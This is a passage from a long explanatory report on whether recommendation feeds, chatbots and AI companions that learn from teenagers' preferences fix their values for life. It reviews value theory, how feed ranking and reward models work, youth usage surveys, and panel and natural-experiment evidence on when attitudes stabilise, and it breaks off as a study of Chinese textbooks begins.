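# Do AI systems that learn from teenagers' preferences fix their values for life?

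## What does it mean for an AI system to fix a young person's values?

Recommendation feeds, chatbots and AI companions all adapt to what people respond to. A feed chooses the next video or post based on what a viewer has watched. A chatbot answers in ways that human raters liked. An AI companion is a chatbot with a persona, which companies offer as a friend, a partner or a character to talk to. Many users are teenagers, and psychologists have long regarded the teenage years as a time when values take shape. The worry is that a system that learns what a 14-year-old likes, and keeps supplying it, might fix what that person cares about as an adult.

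In an invented example, a 14-year-old boy pauses on a video about buying limited-edition trainers and reselling them at a profit. He watches it to the end, then watches two more. Within a week, videos about reselling fill much of his feed, and over the following months it widens to include people who got rich young, such as day traders and owners of online shops. He asks a chatbot how to price a pair of shoes, later how to register a business, and later still whether university is worth the money. The chatbot has stored a note that he wants to work for himself, and it bases its answers on that. Four years later he has some savings, a low opinion of university and a firm belief that what people earn shows what they are worth, though at 14 he had no view on either subject.

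The feed and the chatbot may have made him want to be rich, but his uncle runs a market stall, half his friends were reselling trainers too, and plenty of boys wanted to be rich before anyone had a phone. He is also only 18, and may think quite differently at 30. Much of the difficulty is in working out what would have to be true before anyone could say the software had fixed his values.

### Preferences, attitudes and values

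The boy changed in three ways that are easy to confuse. A preference is what a person would choose or rate higher at a given moment, as when he now picks a reselling video over football highlights. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, such as his low opinion of university. A value is a broad goal that guides choices across many situations. His belief about earnings comes close to one, since it could affect whom he admires, what work he takes and how he votes. Preferences can change in an afternoon while attitudes and values stay the same, so an experiment showing that a feed changes what people click on doesn't establish whether it changes what they value.

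*Values and value-related responses in early adolescence* (Zammit, Giordmaina and colleagues, 2026) summarises the most widely used account of values, by the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz treats values as desirable goals that hold across situations and differ in importance from person to person. He sorts them into four broad groups. Openness to change covers independence and a readiness for new experience. Conservation covers security, conformity and tradition. Self-enhancement covers achievement, status and personal advantage. Self-transcendence covers concern for others and acceptance of difference. The groups lie on a continuum where neighbours are compatible and opposites tend to conflict. For example, pursuing status tends to conflict with concern for others, and seeking novelty tends to conflict with seeking security.

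On this account, nearly everyone holds all of these values to some degree, but people rank them differently. A change of values is therefore mostly a change of priorities. When the boy was 15, his existing wish for status rose above something else he valued.

A teenager already ranks some values above others when he first uses a feed, though that ranking can still change. Zammit and colleagues describe a study of 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in six countries, who could already tell Schwartz's groups of values apart and generally put self-transcendence first and self-enhancement last. A second study, of 4,615 children aged 6 to 12, found that their value systems moved closer to the structure Schwartz's theory predicts as they grew.

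Values are also harder to observe than clicks. Zammit and colleagues surveyed 718 Year 7 and 615 Year 8 students in Malta, aged roughly 11 to 13, and found strong support for principles of fairness and care. Answers varied more on questions about conduct, such as admitting a mistake, challenging unfair treatment or responding to harm online. What young people endorse is related to what they report doing, but neither can substitute for the other. A feed's logs record only a narrow range of conduct.

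Long-running studies cited by Zammit and colleagues suggest that repeated behaviour can change a person's value priorities, as well as being changed by them. If so, a system might strengthen a value without arguing for it, just by changing what a teenager does every day.

### How feeds and chatbots learn from their users

A feed starts with a log. The app records what appeared on the screen, how long the viewer stayed, and whether he finished the video, liked it, shared it or swiped away. Engineers use millions of such records to train a model that predicts how a given viewer will respond to a given item. When the boy opens the app, the system gathers some hundreds of candidate videos, predicts his response to each and ranks them by a score. In simplified form:

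score = w₁ × P(finish) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Each P is a predicted probability, and each w is a weight the company chose. In a made-up example with weights of 1, 2 and 4, a reselling video with probabilities of 0.70, 0.05 and 0.02 scores 0.88, and a football clip with 0.50, 0.10 and 0.01 scores 0.74. The reselling video ranks first, even though the boy is twice as likely to press "like" on the football clip. In any system that ranks this way, "what the user prefers" means whatever the company decided to count.

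The model learns from other people as well as from the boy. A few seconds' pause is enough for it to group him with viewers who paused at the same place and start showing him what held their attention next. His feed can therefore move from trainers to day trading without his ever having asked about it. The log also records only his responses to what the feed showed him, so it contains nothing about a marine biology video he might have loved but never saw.

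Chatbots learn differently. Engineers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. People then compare pairs of the model's answers to the same question and mark the better one. From these comparisons the engineers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. A common method fits the scores so that

chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

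If two answers have equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either one. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead about 88%. The engineers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores. Companies add other kinds of training, such as rewards for code that runs correctly, and some collect thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users.

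The chatbot that the boy opens at 14 has learned what a good answer looks like from many people, probably mostly adults, but it has learned nothing about him. With stored memory, the service saves notes or extracts from his earlier conversations and gives the model the relevant ones along with his new question. This doesn't change the underlying model, but its answers now draw on notes such as "wants to work for himself", which he said at 14 and may no longer mean at 17. Unless he or the software revises that note, it will keep influencing the advice he gets.

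Either system could make the boy value money more without anyone intending it. A later section discusses whether training can still reward a system for changing its users.

### How many young people use them

Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit that rates media for families, surveyed a nationally representative group of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17 and found that 65% had used AI in their free time. Supreet Mann, Common Sense Media's director of research, reports in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) that the share rises from 36% of 9-year-olds to 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% by age 13, the official minimum age for the most popular chatbots. Among teenagers, 47% use AI at least weekly.

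Other surveys give higher numbers, mostly because they asked something broader. Common Sense Media (2026) reported in June that 86% of the same age group used AI, but that survey counted any use, not just use in free time. In Britain, Ofcom, the communications regulator, reported in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) that children were more likely to use chatbots than adults, two thirds of whom do. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) describes a survey of 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 in August and September, in which 81% of those online had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the 81% for ages 11 to 17 instead, and adds that 35% of the children who use chatbots do so daily.

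It is much less certain how many young people treat a chatbot as company. Among the British users, 53% named schoolwork as a reason and only 9% named company or someone to talk to. Yet when the JED Foundation, an American mental health organisation, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17, nearly two thirds said they used chatbots both for schoolwork and as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR that before a chemistry test he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He fits the American category easily but might not tick "company" on the British form. An even larger share of American teenagers, 72%, had at least once tried a product that people use as a companion, according to Common Sense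 Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025).

Teenagers spend far more of the day on feeds. In the Youth Endowment Fund's *Children, violence and vulnerability* (2026), nearly 10,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales reported spending an average of 4.3 hours a day on social media, rising from 3.8 hours at 13 to 4.8 at 17. At the average rate, the boy in the example would spend a little over 6,000 hours there between 14 and 18. People are poor judges of their own screen time, and some of those hours go on messaging friends, but most of the activity seems to be watching. In Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), 65% of the 8-to-17-year-olds on social media mainly read, watch, follow or "like", and about a third post, share or comment.

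Teenagers also see a lot of content they didn't look for, at least where anyone has measured it. When Ofcom asked 11-to-17-year-olds how they had come across harmful content, 35% said it was while scrolling their feed. The Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, cites two more Ofcom figures: 21% came across such content in comments, up from 14%, and just 1% by searching for it. Few children look for harmful posts, so the same split may not hold for football or trainers. Still, the figures are a measure of how much a ranking system can show teenagers without their asking for it.

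Heavy use is weak evidence of liking. In a Common Sense Media survey, 11% of the teenagers who use AI said they enjoy it "a lot". The gap between use and enjoyment was wider for AI than for any other medium in the survey. Asked which one platform they couldn't live without, 32% of teenagers chose YouTube, and 4% of young people overall chose ChatGPT. Mann suggests that AI may be a tool, which nobody expects to love, or that teenagers may be ambivalent about using it. Either way, a company that infers preferences from time spent will sometimes infer them wrongly. If exposure alone shapes values, feeds are the first place to look for that effect.

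### Four claims in one

In this report, value lock-in means that an AI system helped form a value during the formative window, roughly from early adolescence to the mid-twenties, and that the value persists after the system's influence ends. The view that lock-in happens and wrongs young people combines four independent claims, which the following sections test in turn.

1. Young people are more open to lasting change than adults are. If a man of 45 would have drifted the same way on the same feed, the boy's age explains nothing, and the problem belongs to users in general.
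2. The systems change what people prefer or value, and do not only match it. The boy may have been heading for business anyway, with a feed that merely noticed early.
3. The change persists. He might delete the app at 20 and find a year later that the man in the sports cars bores him.
4. The outcome is worse than what would have happened otherwise, or less his own.

It is hard to tell whether a feed has matched a young person's values or changed them. A rising share of reselling videos in the boy's log could mean that the feed found an existing taste or that it created one. Research on friendship faces the same problem. Teenagers resemble their friends in what they value, and in the work that Zammit and colleagues review, this resemblance is associated with both selection, in which young people choose friends like themselves, and influence, in which they then grow more like those friends.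 For feeds, the cleanest way to separate the two is an experiment that randomly assigns different feeds to similar people and compares them afterwards.

A value can persist without being fixed. If the boy still uses the same feed at 30 and still admires the same people, the feed may be sustaining his admiration, which could fade once he stopped using it. His circumstances could also be locked in even if his values change. He might lose all interest in money at 25 and still live with the results of having skipped university at 18.

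The last claim is the only one that measurement alone can't settle, because it requires a standard for judging values. "Worse" and "less his own" are also separate judgments, and one can be true without the other. A girl whose feed leads her to astronomy, and who is glad of it at 30, has been permanently changed by a ranking system, but few people would want to protect her from that. Another girl might end up kind and content through a process she would have resented had she understood it. Both outcomes have to be compared with what would have happened otherwise, which for a 14-year-old would have been some other mixture of influences from parents, friends, school and television.

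## When do values and attitudes become stable?

The worry about feeds and teenagers rests on an older idea, that people's values are easy to change in youth and hard to change later. Psychologists and sociologists test this idea with panel studies, in which they ask the same people the same questions in several rounds, called waves, usually a year or more apart. If the boy who watched the reselling videos had joined a panel at 14, researchers could compare his answers about money at 14, 16 and 18 with each other and with those of other people his age.

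### How researchers measure stability

Suppose a class of 14-year-olds rates the importance of being rich on a ten-point scale, and two years later every pupil's rating is one point higher. The rise in the average is called mean-level change. The pupils are still in the same order, and the two sets of ratings correlate perfectly, so rank-order stability is 1. If instead half the class rises by three points and the other half falls by three, the average stays the same but the order is scrambled.

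A feed could cause either pattern. If it led every teenager to value money more, by the same amount, the average would rise but the correlation would not change. If it led some teenagers to value money more and others to value it less, the correlation would fall but the average might not change. Anyone looking for the influence of feeds in panel data therefore needs both measures.

Measurement error also pulls the correlation between survey waves below 1, even when nobody has changed. A 15-year-old who is asked how much being rich matters to him may tick 4 on Monday and 3 on Thursday without having changed his mind, perhaps because he was tired or read the question differently. This error can also distort comparisons between ages. If 13-year-olds answer more carelessly than 30-year-olds, they will look more changeable than they are.

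With only two waves, researchers can't tell error from change. A third wave helps because real change builds up over time and random error doesn't. Let R be the reliability of a question, meaning the share of the variation in answers that isn't error, and let s₁₂ and s₂₃ be the true stability from wave 1 to wave 2 and from wave 2 to wave 3. The correlations that researchers observe are then

r₁₂ = R × s₁₂

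r₂₃ = R × s₂₃

r₁₃ = R × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Multiplying the top two equations and dividing by the bottom one gives the reliability, R = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃. For example, if neighbouring waves correlate at 0.54 and the first and last waves at 0.486, reliability is 0.60 and true stability over each interval is 0.54 / 0.60, or 0.90. Someone who saw only the 0.54 correlation would think these people were highly changeable. If all three correlations were 0.60, the same calculation would give a true stability of 1, and error would account for all the apparent change.

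The calculation assumes that the question is equally reliable in every wave and that each change starts from where the last one left people. Later researchers pointed out that the second assumption may not hold.

### The impressionable years and their rivals

Krosnick and Alwin (1989), in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, ran the best-known test of when attitudes settle. They used three American election panels (1956 to 1960, 1972 to 1976, and 1980) to compare two hypotheses. The impressionable years hypothesis is that people are very open to attitude change in late adolescence and early adulthood, after which their openness drops steeply and stays low for life. The increasing persistence hypothesis is that people grow a little more resistant with every decade. Both predict that a 20-year-old will change more than a 60-year-old, but only increasing persistence predicts that a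 35-year-old will still be clearly more changeable than a 60-year-old.

Krosnick and Alwin estimated the stability of political attitudes separately from the unreliability of the questions. The results supported the impressionable years hypothesis and went against the increasing persistence hypothesis. Stability was low among the youngest adults and rose early in adulthood instead of building up decade by decade. People aged 66 to 83 gave less consistent answers over time, but after allowing for error, Krosnick and Alwin found that this group was answering less precisely and that their attitudes had not become more changeable.

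Russo and Stattin's *Stability and change in youths' political interest* describes two hypotheses that are more extreme. Under lifelong openness, people keep adapting their attitudes to new experience until they die, while under lifelong persistence, what they learn early endures. Hardly any of the evidence fits either hypothesis well. The remaining question is how steeply openness drops and when. Election panels are poorly suited to showing when, because they mostly cover people old enough to vote, so their youngest participants are already late in the formative period. An attitude that had settled at 15 would look settled from the first wave of the survey.

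### Panels that start at 12 or 13

A few researchers have started earlier. Rekker, Keijsers and colleagues (2015), in *Political attitudes in adolescence and emerging adulthood*, followed 1,302 Dutch people between the ages of 12 and 31 over three waves. They recruited several age groups at once and joined the overlapping age ranges to cover two decades of life in less time. They studied ethnocentrism, which here means opposition to a multicultural society, and support for reducing economic inequality.

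Both attitudes became more stable and less extreme with age. On average, opposition to redistribution and to multiculturalism rose around late adolescence, following a curve rather than a straight line. If the boy in the example turns against redistribution at 17, he may be doing what many people do at that age, and a researcher who followed only him and his feed could easily attribute the change to the feed.

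Rekker and colleagues also found that regional differences in ethnocentrism developed among young people as they lived in a new area, and that the gap between more and less educated people widened with age. Attitudes at this stage evidently respond to where people live and whom they live among. But people who move choose their destinations, so comparing regions can't fully separate the effect of a place from the kind of person who goes there.

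The Swedish study by Russo and Stattin gives the clearest numbers by age. They asked 2,621 people in Örebro, "How interested are you in politics?" and asked again two years later. The participants were in five groups, aged 13, 16, 20, 22 and 26 at the start. Corrected for measurement error, the correlation between the two answers was 0.47 for those who began at 13, 0.72 for those who began at 16, and 0.85 for those who began at 26. The share whose answers moved at most one step on the five-point scale rose from 78% in the youngest group to 95% in the oldest.

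Most of the gain in stability thus came before 18. Russo and Stattin concluded that the impressionable years for political interest are early adolescence, and possibly earlier. The textbook version of the hypothesis places them in the late teens and early twenties.

The correction may overstate stability in the older groups, because Russo and Stattin had a third wave of data only for the two youngest. They estimated more error at 13 than at 16, then applied the 16-year-olds' figure to everyone older. If people in their twenties answer more precisely than 16-year-olds do, their true stability was somewhat lower than 0.85. The uncorrected correlations also rose with age, so that pattern doesn't depend on the correction. Russo and Stattin also used a single question to measure interest in politics, which is not strictly an attitude or a value.

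The averages followed a different pattern. Mean interest barely changed between 13 and 15, rose from 2.47 at 15 to 3.07 at 20, and then stayed nearly level until 28. The 16-year-olds illustrate why both kinds of measure are necessary. Their correlation was statistically indistinguishable from that of the 20-year-olds, but significantly fewer of them gave the same answer twice. Many had become more interested together, keeping the same rank relative to one another.

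Low stability at 13 may mean that a 13-year-old is easy to influence, which adds to the worry about lock-in, but it also means that whatever he picks up then has a good chance of being gone by 15. If each interval's change builds on the one before, multiplying the Swedish correlations (0.47 × 0.72) gives a correlation of about 0.34 between interest at 13 and at 18, ignoring the year between 15 and 16. Interest at 13 would then account for only about 11% of the differences between people at 18. On these figures, an influence at 16 or 17, when views are still changing but becoming more stable, could be more likely to last than the same influence at 13.

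### Do values settle like attitudes?

Many theorists expect values to stay stable once people reach adulthood. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Germany's largest household panel. The researchers selected people born between 1966 and 1978. When the panel first included questions about values in 1990, these people were about 21 on average and the youngest were 14; by the last wave in 2016, they were about 45 on average. The questions came from an older instrument, so the researchers first gave it to 1,027 other people along with a standard questionnaire and checked that its items matched Schwartz's four groups of values.

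| Value group | Correlation, 1990 to 1992 | Correlation, 2012 to 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Conservation | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Self-transcendence | 0.35 | 0.56 |

All four groups of values became more stable between the early twenties and the forties. The raw figures probably understate the gain, because the last interval was four years long and the first only two, which gave people more time to change. But the panel recruited new households along the way, and many people in the last interval weren't in the first. The correlations also aren't corrected for error. The figure for self-transcendence had already reached 0.56 between 1992 and 1995, when the participants were still in their mid-twenties, which suggests that something odd about one of the early waves helped produce the 0.35.

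Average values kept changing well past the formative window. Between 1990 and 2016, the mean for self-enhancement fell from about 3.2 to 2.9 on a four-point scale, and the mean for conservation rose from about 3.1 to 3.5. Much of this change happened between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties. The label "conservation" can be misleading, because the items used to measure it in this panel asked about a happy partnership and having children. A man who becomes a father at 31 and now rates having children as very important has changed, but he may not care more about tradition or public order. Because everyone in the sample was born within about twelve years of each other, the data also can't fully separate the effects of ageing from those of German history.

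The boy's belief about earnings is closest to self-enhancement, the group of values that covers success and being able to afford things. If he resembles these Germans, he will probably care less about money at 40 than at 20. He could still care about it more than most 40-year-olds do, and a feed could be part of the reason. Whether that value would count as fixed depends on whether the comparison is with his younger self or with people his age.

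In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed a Dutch panel of 1,599 people aged 16 to 84 from 2008 to 2020. The average rank-order correlation of their values over the twelve years was 0.34 among Millennials (the youngest generation in the study), 0.43 in Generation X and 0.47 among Baby-boomers. The gap was wider for self-direction, which covers independence of thought and action, at 0.27 among Millennials and 0.57 among Baby-boomers. The average levels of values also changed most among Millennials.

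Shorter intervals in the same panel suggest that much of the apparent change is noise, which would help explain why those correlations look low even for people in middle age. Across the whole sample, answers given one year apart correlated at about 0.54, and answers given three years apart at about 0.53. Real change would have built up over time, but most of the shortfall from 1 was there after one year and hardly grew over the next two. If 0.54 is roughly the highest correlation these questions allow, the full sample's twelve-year figure of 0.44 corresponds to a true stability of about 0.8. The same calculation gives about 0.6 for Millennials, if their answers contain as much error as everyone else's. So values in the youngest generation did shift more, but they were still fairly stable.

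Both of those panels start too late to cover most of adolescence. To find out which young people's values change, Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *Value incoherence precedes value change*, pooled 13 longitudinal samples of children and adolescents, 7,126 participants in all, from Australia, Israel, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. They call a child's values incoherent when they depart from the pattern in Schwartz's theory, for example when the child rates independence and obedience as equally important, or values achievement highly but status not at all. They scored each child's incoherence at the first wave and correlated it with how much the child's values changed afterwards.

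Children whose values were less coherent changed more. The pooled correlations ran from 0.29 to 0.40 when the researchers measured coherence against the typical pattern in a child's own sample, and from 0.15 to 0.20 when they used the pattern in Schwartz's theory. Age made almost no difference to this relationship, although older samples were more coherent overall. Children may find conflicting priorities uncomfortable or hard to act on, and resolve them by changing. If so, how readily a 14-year-old's values change would depend partly on how coherent they already are, and age would be only a rough guide.

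Careless answers could also explain the link between incoherent values and later change. A child who answers carelessly at the first wave will produce an incoherent pattern, and will also seem to change by the second, when the careless answers come out differently. Consistent with this, the association was generally weaker when the researchers measured change as a trend over three or more waves, which evens out some of the noise, than when they subtracted one wave from the next. It didn't vanish, but Daniel and colleagues note that they have shown an association without a mechanism. Their result suggests which children may be most open to change, but researchers would need better measurement to be sure.

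### Lasting change or a passing deviation

Noise makes change in attitudes hard to measure, and even genuine change may not last. Someone can sincerely become more hostile to banks during a financial crisis, then return to their earlier view two years later. A change that fades is hardly more useful than measurement error for answering the lock-in question. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) presents a test designed to detect only change that persists.

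They start from two simple models of how a person answers the same question year after year. In the active updating model, each answer is the previous answer plus the effect of whatever has happened since:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

In the settled dispositions model, each answer is a fixed personal baseline, U, plus some passing influence or error:

yₜ = U + vₜ

Suppose a survey asks a woman in several waves whether she supports some policy, on a five-point scale. She answers 2 in the first wave and 4 in the second. If she is an updater, whatever moved her to 4 still affects her, so the best guess for her third answer is 4. If she has a settled disposition, her first two answers are equally rough measurements of the same baseline, so the best guess is their average, 3.

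Kiley and Vaisey put both possibilities into one equation and let the data choose the weights:

expected y₃ = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

Here α is a constant and β measures how well the earlier two answers together predict the third. If people answered at random, β would be 0. The key parameter is φ, the share of the weight that goes to the second answer. A φ of 0.5 means both earlier answers count equally, which indicates a settled disposition, while a φ of 1 means only the second counts, which indicates lasting change. With β at 1 and α at 0, a φ of 0.6 would put the woman's expected third answer at 3.2, much closer to the average of her first two answers than to her second.

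The equation was applied to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Three panels each answered three times, at two-year intervals, between 2006 and 2014. For 75 of the questions, about 40%, equal weights fitted best and there was no sign of lasting change. For most questions, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6.

One of their examples shows how little lasting change that implies. Asked whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first and second waves. If all of them had settled dispositions, the order of their answers would carry no information, and about half of them, roughly 129, would give their second answer again in the third wave. In fact 147 did, a surplus of 18 people, or under 1% of the sample. Assuming that lasting changers all keep their new view and the rest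 split evenly, the estimate rises to 37 people, or 1.6%. This question also showed more updating than most, with a φ of 0.62, in the top quarter.

The questions that showed lasting change tended to be ones where something outside the person had changed or supported the new answer. Confidence in the people running the executive branch showed the most lasting change, but the president changed during the study, so people were judging someone new. Views on gay rights changed durably among adults in general, at a time when political leaders were publicly changing their positions. Habits with outside support, such as going to church or meeting friends in a bar, also tended to last, because the company makes them easier to keep up. By the same reasoning, the boy's belief about money would be more likely to last if he built a business and a circle of friends around it than if he only watched videos.

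The results by age only partly fit the impressionable years hypothesis. Of the 108 questions with some sign of updating, only 22 showed a consistent difference between younger and older adults, and in 8 of those older people updated more. That leaves 14 questions out of 183 on which young adults were clearly more open to lasting change. These include some important ones, such as whether people can be trusted and whether respondents called themselves liberal or conservative. On those two, all evidence of updating disappeared after the age of 30, which fits the hypothesis. On others, including how much the government should spend on health care, updating declined with age but didn't stop, which looks more like the increasing persistence that Krosnick and Alwin had rejected.

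A year later, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) repeated the analysis with a different statistical method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*. Their original method tested only how well each model predicted the third answer, while the new one tested how well each model fitted the whole pattern of answers. They also analysed the three panels separately, which gave 536 sets of data from the same 183 questions. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of these and active updating in 16%, with the rest too close to call. Updating fitted better in all three panels for only three questions, which were about reading a newspaper, going to a bar, and having a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method, since a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it.

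The second test shows that the conclusion doesn't depend on one equation, but it used the same questions and respondents, so it isn't new evidence about people. "Settled" here means only that a person's answers stay around the same baseline. The answers can still differ in every wave, and Vaisey and Kiley say explicitly that a settled attitude can change permanently if circumstances change.

The method has limitations that matter for feeds. Random error pushes φ towards 0.5, so answers to noisy questions look more settled than they are. A shift that moved everyone by the same amount would be absorbed into the constant α, so the method would miss it. Kiley and Vaisey also warn that if people made lasting changes between every pair of waves, their answers would be hard to distinguish from settled dispositions measured badly. That risk is small with 50-year-olds but could be large with 14-year-olds.

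### How much do adults go on changing?

Four years is also a short time. Suppose that 1% of adults change their minds for good on some issue every two years. That would be very hard to see in a four-year panel, but over 40 years it would add up to nearly a fifth of the population if mostly different people changed each time.

Longer panels do show this kind of slow change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) combined six long-running panels from five countries, with 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits, and found that people change persistently through adult life. The changes were small next to the stable differences between people, and they depended partly on people's earlier experiences. Answers also varied considerably from year to year. People born more recently differed more in how they changed, with some moving one way and some another.

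If adults' views change because their lives change, the change should show up around major life events. Keskintürk (2024), in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, examined six: marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement. The data came from four panels in Germany, Switzerland and Britain and covered 40 political outcomes, including trust in other people and views on immigration and public spending. Keskintürk compared how people's views changed from before an event to after it with how views changed over the same years among similar people who hadn't yet been through it. This removes the effect of whatever was happening to everyone at the time, such as an election or a recession.

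The median effect was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 43 of the 240 estimates were statistically distinguishable from zero. Even major life events such as becoming a parent or losing a job barely changed people's politics on average.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Lersch asked whether people change as they get older. Keskintürk objects that this can't show that life events are responsible, because age bundles together everything that can happen to a person, from a divorce to a persuasive politician. But life events can change many people even when their average effect is near zero. If parenthood makes one person more conservative and another less so, the two changes cancel out, as Keskintürk acknowledges. In the same data, about a third of the individual trajectories moved by more than a quarter of the scale over the years, though some of that movement will be error.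 The evidence supports slow and mostly modest change in adulthood, with no standard life event pushing people in a common direction.

A first job was the partial exception. After starting work, people's views on immigration shifted by 0.08 to 0.10 of the scale, usually in a conservative direction, and their trust in others fell. The effects were larger among those who started before about age 21, whose answers moved by 0.23 on trust and 0.20 on trade unions. These are a few striking results picked from hundreds of subgroup estimates, some of which would be large by chance. Keskintürk also points out that people that young may have been changing anyway. Still, it is suggestive that the biggest changes in a study of adults were among its youngest participants.

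### What adult panels can't show about ages 12 to 17

The American panels that Kiley and Vaisey used begin at age 18, so a view that shows no lasting change from then on could have settled at 17 or at 9. Kiley and Vaisey reasonably infer that many opinions about gender, race and family form before adulthood, but their data can't show at what age, or whether an opinion changed direction several times before it settled.

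Some of the process starts before the teenage years. *The Emerging Structure of Political Preferences in Childhood* (Keskintürk, Johnston and Vaisey, 2026) reports a survey of 228 children in North Carolina, nearly all aged 10 to 12, using questions written for adults. On every issue, most of the children gave an opinion, even though the researchers had told them that "don't know" was an acceptable answer. Their opinions followed the same left–right pattern as adults' opinions, but less closely. The average correlation between any two answers was 0.24 among the children and 0.47 among their parents. The children mostly shared their parents' feelings about presidential candidates, but agreed only weakly with their parents on most policy issues.

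These families were more educated than average, and the survey took place around a presidential election, so other 11-year-olds may have fewer opinions. Even so, researchers now have evidence of loosely connected views at 11 and largely settled ones in adulthood, but little evidence about the years in between. The Swedish survey covers ages 13 to 18, but it followed one group from 13 to 15 and another from 16 to 18. To learn whether a change at 14 lasts, researchers would have to question the same people at least three times in their teens and keep questioning them into their thirties. Keskintürk and colleagues surveyed children only once, and they call for research that tracks children into young adulthood.

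Even a complete record of when teenagers' values change wouldn't show what changed them. A correlation of 0.47 at 13 is equally consistent with a boy being changed by his feed and with his moving school, falling out with his friends or simply growing up. The adult panels are also limited by their date. The youngest Americans in them turned 13 in about 2005, the year YouTube opened, so personalised video feeds watched for several hours a day didn't settle their views before they were 18.

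## Do experiences in the formative years leave a lasting mark?

Adults' views could settle in their twenties even if nothing that happened to them at 15 had any effect, because a temperament that emerges with age, a steady job or a steady set of friends could also keep their views stable. Ideally, researchers would give some teenagers an experience, withhold it from others and return twenty years later. Personalised video feeds are too new for a twenty-year follow-up. Researchers instead have natural experiments, in which something unrelated to people's values, such as the shape of a mountain or the date of a school reform, determined who had an experience.

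### Entertainment television in Italy

The closest precedent for a feed is a commercial television network with almost no political content. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2018) studies Mediaset, which the businessman Silvio Berlusconi assembled from small local stations in the early 1980s. Light entertainment filled 63% of its airtime and films another 27%, and it had no news programmes until 1991. The share of Italians who could receive it well rose from about half in 1985 to nearly all by 1990. Berlusconi founded a political party, Forza Italia, only in December 1993.

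Towns with early reception tended to be richer and more urban, so simply comparing them with other towns would be misleading. Durante and colleagues therefore calculated how strong the signal was in each of Italy's 8,100 municipalities in 1985, and how strong it would have been with no hills in the way. A ridge could give two towns equally far from a transmitter very different reception. They compared towns within the same small area, adjusting for altitude, income and education. In these comparisons, reception in 1985 had no clear relationship with how the towns voted between 1976 and 1992, which suggests that the differences in reception were close to accidental.

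Forza Italia's share of the vote in 1994 was 0.85 percentage points higher in towns where Mediaset's signal was one standard deviation stronger. The gap was 1.02 points in 2008 and disappeared in 2013, when the same towns leaned towards the Five Star Movement, a new populist party with quite different policies. Every town had Mediaset by 1990, so the gap comes from extra years of game shows and films, about three by the researchers' estimate.

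The results by age don't fit the idea of a formative window, even though the evidence above looks like strong support for it. Durante and colleagues used election surveys and an adult skills test to estimate the effects separately by people's age in 1985. The table gives the change associated with a signal one standard deviation stronger.

| Age in 1985 | Voting for Forza Italia | Numeracy score | Interested in politics | Mainly watching Mediaset news |
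|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | +7.8 points | −16.8 | −14.7 points | no clear effect |
| 10 to 24 | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| 55 and over | +9.8 points | not tested | no clear effect | +17 points |

The group aged 10 to 24 covers almost exactly the years supposed to be most formative, yet early reception had no detectable effect on how its members voted. One possible reason is that they watched less television than young children and pensioners did. Across the age groups, the effect on voting was larger where people watched more. Teenagers are among the heavy users of feeds, so the Italian result is only limited reassurance about how feeds affect them.

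The comparison is also between early and slightly later access to Mediaset, since nobody went without it for long. An 8-year-old in a town with poor reception had Mediaset by the age of 13 at the latest, so a child of the same age with good reception did most of their extra viewing in childhood.

As adults, the children who watched early did worse on tests of numeracy and literacy, took less interest in politics and joined fewer associations. Durante and colleagues suggest that entertainment had displaced reading, study and time with other people, and that this left viewers more open to politicians who spoke simply. The children don't seem to have absorbed a set of values, though. Early viewers of all ages were more likely to agree that politicians only want your vote, but no more likely to oppose abortion or equal rights for same-sex couples. A feed could likewise have a lasting effect without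 locking in a teenager's values, by taking up hours in which he would have learned something else and so changing how he votes or works at 35.

Estimates for subgroups like these are less certain than the overall result because the skills test covered only 4,598 people of all ages. Military records cover about 1.36 million young men who were 7 to 12 in 1985. Those with early reception also scored lower, but by an average of only 0.02 to 0.05 points on a seven-point scale.

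### Textbooks written to change opinions

Unlike Mediaset's managers, who wanted an audience, China's government set out to change opinions when it introduced new school textbooks, province by province, between 2004 and 2010. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, used the staggered dates to estimate the books' effect. Because provinces switched in different years, students of nearly the same age had studied from different books. If the gap in opinions between older and younger students widens in a province just when the books change, and doesn't widen elsewhere, the books are the likely cause.

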